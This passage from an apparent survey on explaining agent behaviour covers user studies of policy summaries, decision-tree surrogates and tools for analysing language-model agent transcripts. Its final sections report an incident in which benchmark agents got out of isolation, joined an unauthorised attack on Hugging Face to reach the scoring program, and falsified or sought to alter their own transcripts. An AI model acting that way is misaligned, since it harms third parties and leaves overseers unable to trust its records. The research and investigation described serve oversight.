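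Two people can also draw different conclusions from the same clips. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) considered two ways a viewer might predict what an agent will do in situations the clips don't show. The viewer might infer the agent's goal and work out what that goal requires, or assume that the agent will do what it did in similar situations. Their study with people found that viewers use different approaches in different contexts, and that choosing clips to suit the viewer's approach can improve performance. If the clips show a CoinRun agent that always collects the coin at the end of the level, a viewer who infers that the coin is the goal would expect the agent to go after a coin placed elsewhere, while a viewer who reasons from similar scenes might expect it to keep running right.

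### Text written by a language model

A language model can describe patterns in an agent's behaviour so that viewers don't have to find them themselves. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) turned 50 episodes of each agent's observations and actions into plain sentences and had a language model summarise them. They tested the summaries on 192 people, using three agents that had to find a key and unlock a door in a small grid. One agent could see everything in front of it, another saw only a three-by-three area, and the third acted at random.

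Participants watched two minutes of an agent's episodes, then rated the written summary and a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video. They strongly preferred the text, rating it higher by an average of about one standard deviation of the differences between each person's two ratings, and 75.5% thought it was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour.

In a second task, participants received one kind of summary and had to pick the matching agent from three 20-second videos. They did better than guessing with either kind, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two for any of the three agents (odds ratios 0.58, 0.76 and 1.39). For the agent with the small field of view, people who read the text were more confident but not significantly more accurate.

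Some participants also thought the text explained more than it could. One wrote that it explained why the agent turned at odd moments, and another that it revealed the strategies and "code" behind the agent's behaviour. But the language model had only a record of the agent's observations, actions and rewards. A statement such as "the agent follows the right-hand wall" may describe that record well even if the network uses no such rule.

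Admoni and colleagues checked the summaries against the judgement of six researchers who had watched the agents. Based on their judgements, the summaries had an average precision of 0.82, with partial agreement counted as half. One sentence described an agent in a different task as frequently checking for walls in its path and in neighbouring squares, and none of the researchers who assessed it agreed.

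### Rating a robot's chance of success

A robot can also explain an action by giving the chance of reaching the goal. Cruz, Young and colleagues tested this idea on Mechanical Turk in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022). They recruited 228 people and analysed the responses of 183, excluding those who finished in under five minutes.

Each participant saw eight robot actions in four settings, with the situation before and after each action. The robot explained itself either with a probability, such as an 89.7% chance of reaching a table, or with a Q-value, such as 0.621. Participants rated each explanation's usefulness from 0 to 10:

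| Self-reported expertise in machine learning | Participants | Q-value | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 out of 10 | 84 | 1.94 | 7.56 |
| 8 to 10 out of 10 | 22 | 7.33 | 8.36 |

For non-experts, the gap is about two standard deviations, which is very large. However, the researchers tested whether each average differed from 5, the middle of the scale, not whether the two kinds of explanation differed from each other. A bare Q-value is also a weak baseline. Non-experts slightly preferred explanations that compared two actions, while experts preferred those that gave one figure.

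The study did not test understanding. Participants rated two of its explanations well above the middle of the scale, even though the probability given in each can't be the whole reason for the robot's choice. In the first, the robot says that it moved right because this gives an 89.7% chance of reaching the table, but a later explanation for the same starting position in a real-world copy of the task puts the chance at 95.8% for moving left. In the second, a robot arm says that it moved right because this gives a 55.1% chance of success, but grabbing an object from the same position gives 60.8%. In both cases, a robot that picked the action most likely to succeed would have done something else.

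### Tree size and the meaning of the tests

None of these studies varied only the size of the tree, which Paleja and colleagues name as future work. The trees that people read were small. Those in Minecraft had three tests each, and the motorway trees came from a collection limited to a depth of four, which allows at most 15 tests. The trees that Farooq and Iqbal fitted to drone controllers have about 1,800 tests each. The evidence that people can use a tree to predict an agent doesn't extend to trees of that size.

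Even small trees did not help everyone. A tree with four leaves gave the Minecraft novices no significant benefit, and people with little computing experience did better with text than with a tree in the motorway task.

The tests in these trees referred to familiar things, such as the angle of a pole or the resources in a chest. One participant in the motorway study said the tree helped by drawing attention to the other car that mattered most to the decision. Readers get no such help from a test on "feature 13", as in ReShap's Atari trees, or on an unlabelled entry of a hidden state. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) argues that algebraic expressions in a tree's tests inevitably make explanations harder to follow. This is plausible, but none of the studies here compared oblique trees, whose tests use weighted sums, with ordinary ones. It is therefore not yet known how many ordinary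 tests a reader would accept in place of one weighted sum.

### Long episodes, memory and misleading explanations

Most participants saw only short pieces of behaviour:

| Study | What participants saw | What the agent's choice depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues | Separate states | Current state |
| *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* | Clips of eight seconds, after one of a minute | Current traffic |
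| Paleja and colleagues | Ten minutes of play, or the building of a whole house | Current state of the game |
| Amir and Amir | Five clips of 40 steps per agent | Current state of the game |
| Admoni and colleagues | Two minutes of episodes that averaged 20 to 70 steps | Current observation |
| Cruz and colleagues | Before and after a single action | Current state |

The Minecraft task comes closest to a long episode with a goal. The partner agent changes its decision tree as the house progresses, but it does this by checking the resources and the state of the building, so it needs no memory. The agent with the three-by-three view needed memory most, because a key could drop out of sight, but its policy used only the current observation. The three experts who tried DRLViz studied an agent with memory, but nobody scored their interpretations against a known answer.

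These studies also do not show how often an unfaithful surrogate misleads people. In the tree studies, the tree was the agent's actual policy, so a participant who read it correctly would be right about the rules. People were most clearly misled in the Pacman study, where the opening clips were genuine recordings but gave a false impression of the best agent.

Researchers could directly test whether people notice an unfaithful surrogate by showing them one with known errors. One candidate is Qian and colleagues' tree for a LunarLander agent, which often picks a different action from the agent's network and earns less than half of the network's return. One group could see this tree while another saw a more faithful tree of the same size. Both groups would then predict the network's actions and landings and say how much they trust the explanation. If the two groups reported equal trust, people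 could not be relied on to notice an unfaithful tree by reading it.

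## Records of long-running language-model agents

Most of the agents described so far chose from a short list of actions, and any memory they had was a vector of numbers. A language-model agent writes its actions as text. Developers first train the model to predict text and then use reinforcement learning, among other methods, to make it better at completing tasks. Many of the agent's actions are tool calls, short pieces of text that make another program run a command, open a file or search the web. The program returns its output as text, which becomes part of the agent's next observation.

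A run can last for hours. According to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, a single transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words). Few people could read a thousand such transcripts.

### How agents write, compress and recall memories

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 218 papers from 2023 to 2025 for *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*. They separate external memory, which sits outside the model in text records, searchable indexes and structured stores, from internal memory. Internal memory, which people can't read directly, includes the model's weights and the numbers that a transformer keeps about text it has already processed.

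The survey describes external memory roughly as a cycle:

1. **Selection.** The agent, or the software around it, decides what enters the context and what stays there.
2. **Recording.** The agent stores what it did and how that turned out.
3. **Compression.** It distils these records into general facts and reusable skills.
4. **Recall.** It retrieves stored entries that seem relevant and puts them back into the context.

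In the survey's example, an agent plans a two-day trip to Tokyo on a budget of $1,500. It looks up the user's saved preferences and drafts an itinerary. Afterwards it stores the user's preference for trains with few transfers and a record that the user accepted the plan.

Compression makes the memory easier to read but less complete. The note about trains doesn't show whether the user dislikes flying or was only thinking of Tokyo. Huang and colleagues also report that agents increasingly learn what to keep through reinforcement learning, instead of following fixed rules written by designers. The choice of what to remember then becomes part of the policy, so an explanation has to cover it too. That is hard to do from the notes alone, because they don't include what the agent decided not to keep.

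### Asking a model to read the transcripts

Transluce's tool, Docent, uses language models to read the transcripts. In the workflow that Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes, a model applies a rubric to each transcript separately, for example to determine whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, and why. Another step then groups the answers by cause. Users can still search for a behaviour and cluster the results, but Transluce's *Search and clustering* no longer recommends this older workflow as the main one. For vague behaviours such as "cheating", Transluce provides tools that turn the word into a detailed decision procedure and record people's judgements of particular runs.

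3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* includes an example from Transluce. GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Using Docent, Transluce traced the drop to time-outs, which ended 49% of the newer model's runs and 29% of the older one's. The extra time-outs would account for the drop if about a third of those runs would otherwise have succeeded. Rerunning both models with more time would test this.

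The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a similar tool, Inspect Scout, which can analyse thousands of transcripts in parallel. Its "scanners" search for features such as refusals or signs that the agent has detected that it is being tested.

These tools only predict which transcripts contain a behaviour, and when the behaviour is rare, even a good model produces many false alarms. Suppose 10 transcripts out of 1,000 contain the behaviour, and the model catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the others. It will flag 9 real cases and about 20 false ones. Someone has to check the flagged transcripts before anyone relies on the count, and also check a sample of the unflagged ones for cases the model missed.

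### Graphs of coding agents' steps

Other methods condense the sequence of actions into a graph. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds graphs from 4,000 trajectories of two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, each run with four language models on real software bugs. Each node is a distinct action, such as viewing a particular file. One kind of link connects each action to the next, and another connects two actions when one covered part of what the other did, such as opening a folder and then a file inside it.

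The method also labels each action as localization (finding the bug), patching (changing the code) or validation (checking the change). Two of the researchers and GPT-5 labelled the tools independently, and the researchers settled any disagreements. An action's label can depend on what came before it, so running a test counts as localization before the first patch and as validation afterwards.

The paper compares two runs that fixed the same bug. By its labelling rules, the runs come to roughly this:

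| Run | Sequence of phases | Steps in each |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent with Devstral-Small | Localize, patch, localize, patch, validate | 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 |
| SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V3 | Localize, patch | 6, 1 |

Both runs count as successes, but the summary shows that the second agent never tested its patch. Across the 4,000 trajectories, failed runs had larger graphs with more returns to earlier actions, while successful ones often went from localization to patching to validation. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) displays these graphs and summarises phase changes across many runs. Most earlier viewers for coding agents replay one run at a time as formatted text.

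Liu and colleagues also used the graphs to intervene while SWE-agent worked. A monitor sent the agent a message when the graph showed a problem, and sometimes returned it to an earlier point. They tried this on 86 cases that had gone wrong in several previous runs, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the results. The problems disappeared in 94.1% of the cases, and the share of bugs fixed rose by 11.9% on average. This suggests that the patterns affect the outcome, though a general reminder to change course might also have helped some of these runs.

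The graph leaves out the agent's written reasoning because the researchers found pieces of reasoning hard to tell apart. It can show that the agent skipped its tests, but not why it skipped them.

### State machines built from transcripts

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, turn transcripts into finite-state machines. Their method reduces each message to an activity, such as "search" or "edit", and arranges the recorded sequences in a tree. It then merges all points that follow the same activity, which leaves one state per activity plus a starting state, and drops most transitions that occurred only once. The machines for twelve public datasets had between 7 and 43 states.

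If many runs go "user, search, edit, search, execute", the two searches become one state, which can lead to either "edit" or "execute". The machine therefore also allows the run "user, search, execute", although no agent did that.

The paper's main check is replay fitness, the share of steps in a new run that the machine allows. On customer-service and web-browsing tasks, it was 1.000. Fitness can be high because the machine is permissive, so the researchers also tried shuffled sequences, and on the datasets they tested the machine rejected at least 99.9% of them. But fitness only measures which steps are possible. To predict the next one, the method counts how often activity $a$ followed state $q$:

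$\hat{P}(a \mid q) = \dfrac{C(q,a) + 1}{\sum_{a'} C(q,a') + |\mathcal{A}|}$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of activities. If six edits and two executions followed "search", and there are four activities, the estimate for an edit is 7/12, or 58%.

A language model that received the machine's state predicted the next step better than one that received workflows extracted from successful runs. It did so on all eight datasets, and the difference was significant on six. Measurements based on the states also helped to predict failure. On the dataset where this worked best, a randomly chosen failed run had a 94% chance of getting a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, compared with 50% for guessing.

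These results are useful for monitoring, but the machine stores only the last activity. Unlike a machine extracted from a recurrent network's hidden state, it would not retain the cue in a T-maze, even if the agent had written the cue in its notes.

Cho and colleagues also built one machine from the runs of four language models on a customer-service benchmark, and it replayed each model's runs perfectly. They take this as evidence that the tools and tasks shape the structure of behaviour more than the model does. The evidence is rather weak, since a pooled machine contains nearly every transition that any of the four made. For the same reason, the machine can't be used to explain how the models differ.

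Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, let states depend on more of the past. A language model first sorts each action and its result into categories. Alergia, the older algorithm that merges histories with similar futures, then turns the sequences of categories into a Markov chain, a diagram of states with a probability on each link. They applied the method to an agent that tests the security of deliberately vulnerable computers, with 20 runs on each of 12 machines.

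In one scenario, the chain shows that the agent finished immediately only 30% of the time after it had found everything it needed. The researchers say they don't know exactly why it kept exploring. The 30% figure is also uncertain. If all 20 runs passed through that state once, six finished immediately, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 54%.

To see whether the chains contained useful knowledge, the researchers used them to advise a smaller model. Without advice, the model succeeded in 3 of 60 runs. It succeeded in 17 with the most successful form of advice, and in 1, 5 and 5 with three other forms. This shows that the chains can hold information about how to do the task, but it doesn't test whether they describe the original agent's reasons.

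### No validated tree surrogate found

We found no decision tree fitted to a long-running language-model agent and validated against the agent's choices in new runs, though one may exist. Fitting one is difficult because a tree needs a fixed set of inputs and a short list of actions, and these agents' inputs and actions are open-ended text. Someone would first have to reduce that text to categories, and the tree could then explain only what the categories preserve.

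The nearest work uses decision trees for other purposes. According to Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, Koohestani and colleagues use tests from decision trees to define the states of a model built from agents' logs. They then use this model to verify the agents while the agents run. *Pando* (2026) trains language models to follow a known decision tree when they make a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to buy a car, based on ten named facts. Researchers can then check whether an explanation method finds the facts that the tree uses. The paper does not claim that the models store their rules as trees, and each of its tasks is a single decision.

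A tree that matched the agent's actions well might still be wrong about the reasons for them. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked when one language model can stand in for another in an explanation. They compared eleven models on classification tasks, removing one piece of the input at a time to see what each answer depended on. Models that gave the same answer often relied on different parts of the input. The gap narrowed when they took the correct answer into account, and it reversed when both models were right.

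### Reading the records of 1,200 agents

The largest test of transcript analysis so far followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI ran a cybersecurity benchmark with agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to join an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out what the agents had done and why.

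The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers had instances of GPT-5.6 Sol search every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, rate what they found and write reports. The reports came to well over a thousand pages. People read selected passages.

The researchers also checked whether the records were complete. They drew 100 messages at random and had the analysis agents look for the action that produced each one. The agents found the action for 93 messages and the likely author of six more. An earlier set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack, contained only about 30% of the relevant activity.

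To infer motives, METR took 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and had the analysis agents tag the reasons that appeared in their transcripts. An agent could have several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored the tasks, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
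| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A restart of the software that the agent's task was about | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Each agent got 3.7 of these tags on average, so a tag is weak evidence that the reason was decisive. When the analysis agents had to pick a main motive, they chose the scoring program for about 60 agents and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. METR says the two were often hard to separate and that it had no time to inspect the classifications closely. It therefore concludes only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand the scoring.

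Caution is also warranted because the analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, including inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. About 5% of the agents in the incident were themselves instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers could not rule out that the model had misled them.

The counts also depended on the rubric. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of agents showed an interest in altering their own transcripts, but the figure rose to around 50% under looser definitions that also covered some other kinds of tampering. A search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten cases, but only three to six were real.

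In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also falsified the record by making a tool call appear to return something it hadn't. The cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but a more careful alteration would have been harder to spot.

The researchers also could not test their account of the agents' motives by experiment, because about 95% of the agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI had since deactivated. With access to that model, they could have fully described the scoring to new agents in a closed simulation and checked whether fewer of them joined.

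### What readable memory leaves out

A model's written reasoning can influence its actions, because the model reads that text before it acts. The rest of the context and habits learned in training also influence its actions, but they may not appear in the reasoning. One OpenAI researcher pointed out to METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This habit might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers, even if their reasoning didn't include it.

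Even when an agent writes down its reasons, the transcript may not show which of them mattered. One agent recognised that the attack was outside the scope of its task and continued anyway, writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Either reason may have been enough, or the agent may have needed both. Finding out would take at least two more runs, one with a solvable task and one without the other agents, and preferably many of each because the model's choices are partly random. METR also found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something interesting. A reader who expects a plan could easily read one into such a transcript.

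Stored notes have a similar problem, since a log can show that the agent loaded a note but not that the note made a difference. The test that Chlenski and colleagues used on single answers could help if researchers removed one note, reran the agent from the same point, and checked whether its choice changed. Suppose an agent in a text version of the T-maze has the note "the cue was left" and turns left. If it still turns left without the note, it may always turn left, or the cue may also appear elsewhere in its context. Changing every mention of the cue to "right" would separate these possibilities. Deleting the note from its file would not be enough if the agent had already loaded it, because a copy would remain in the context.
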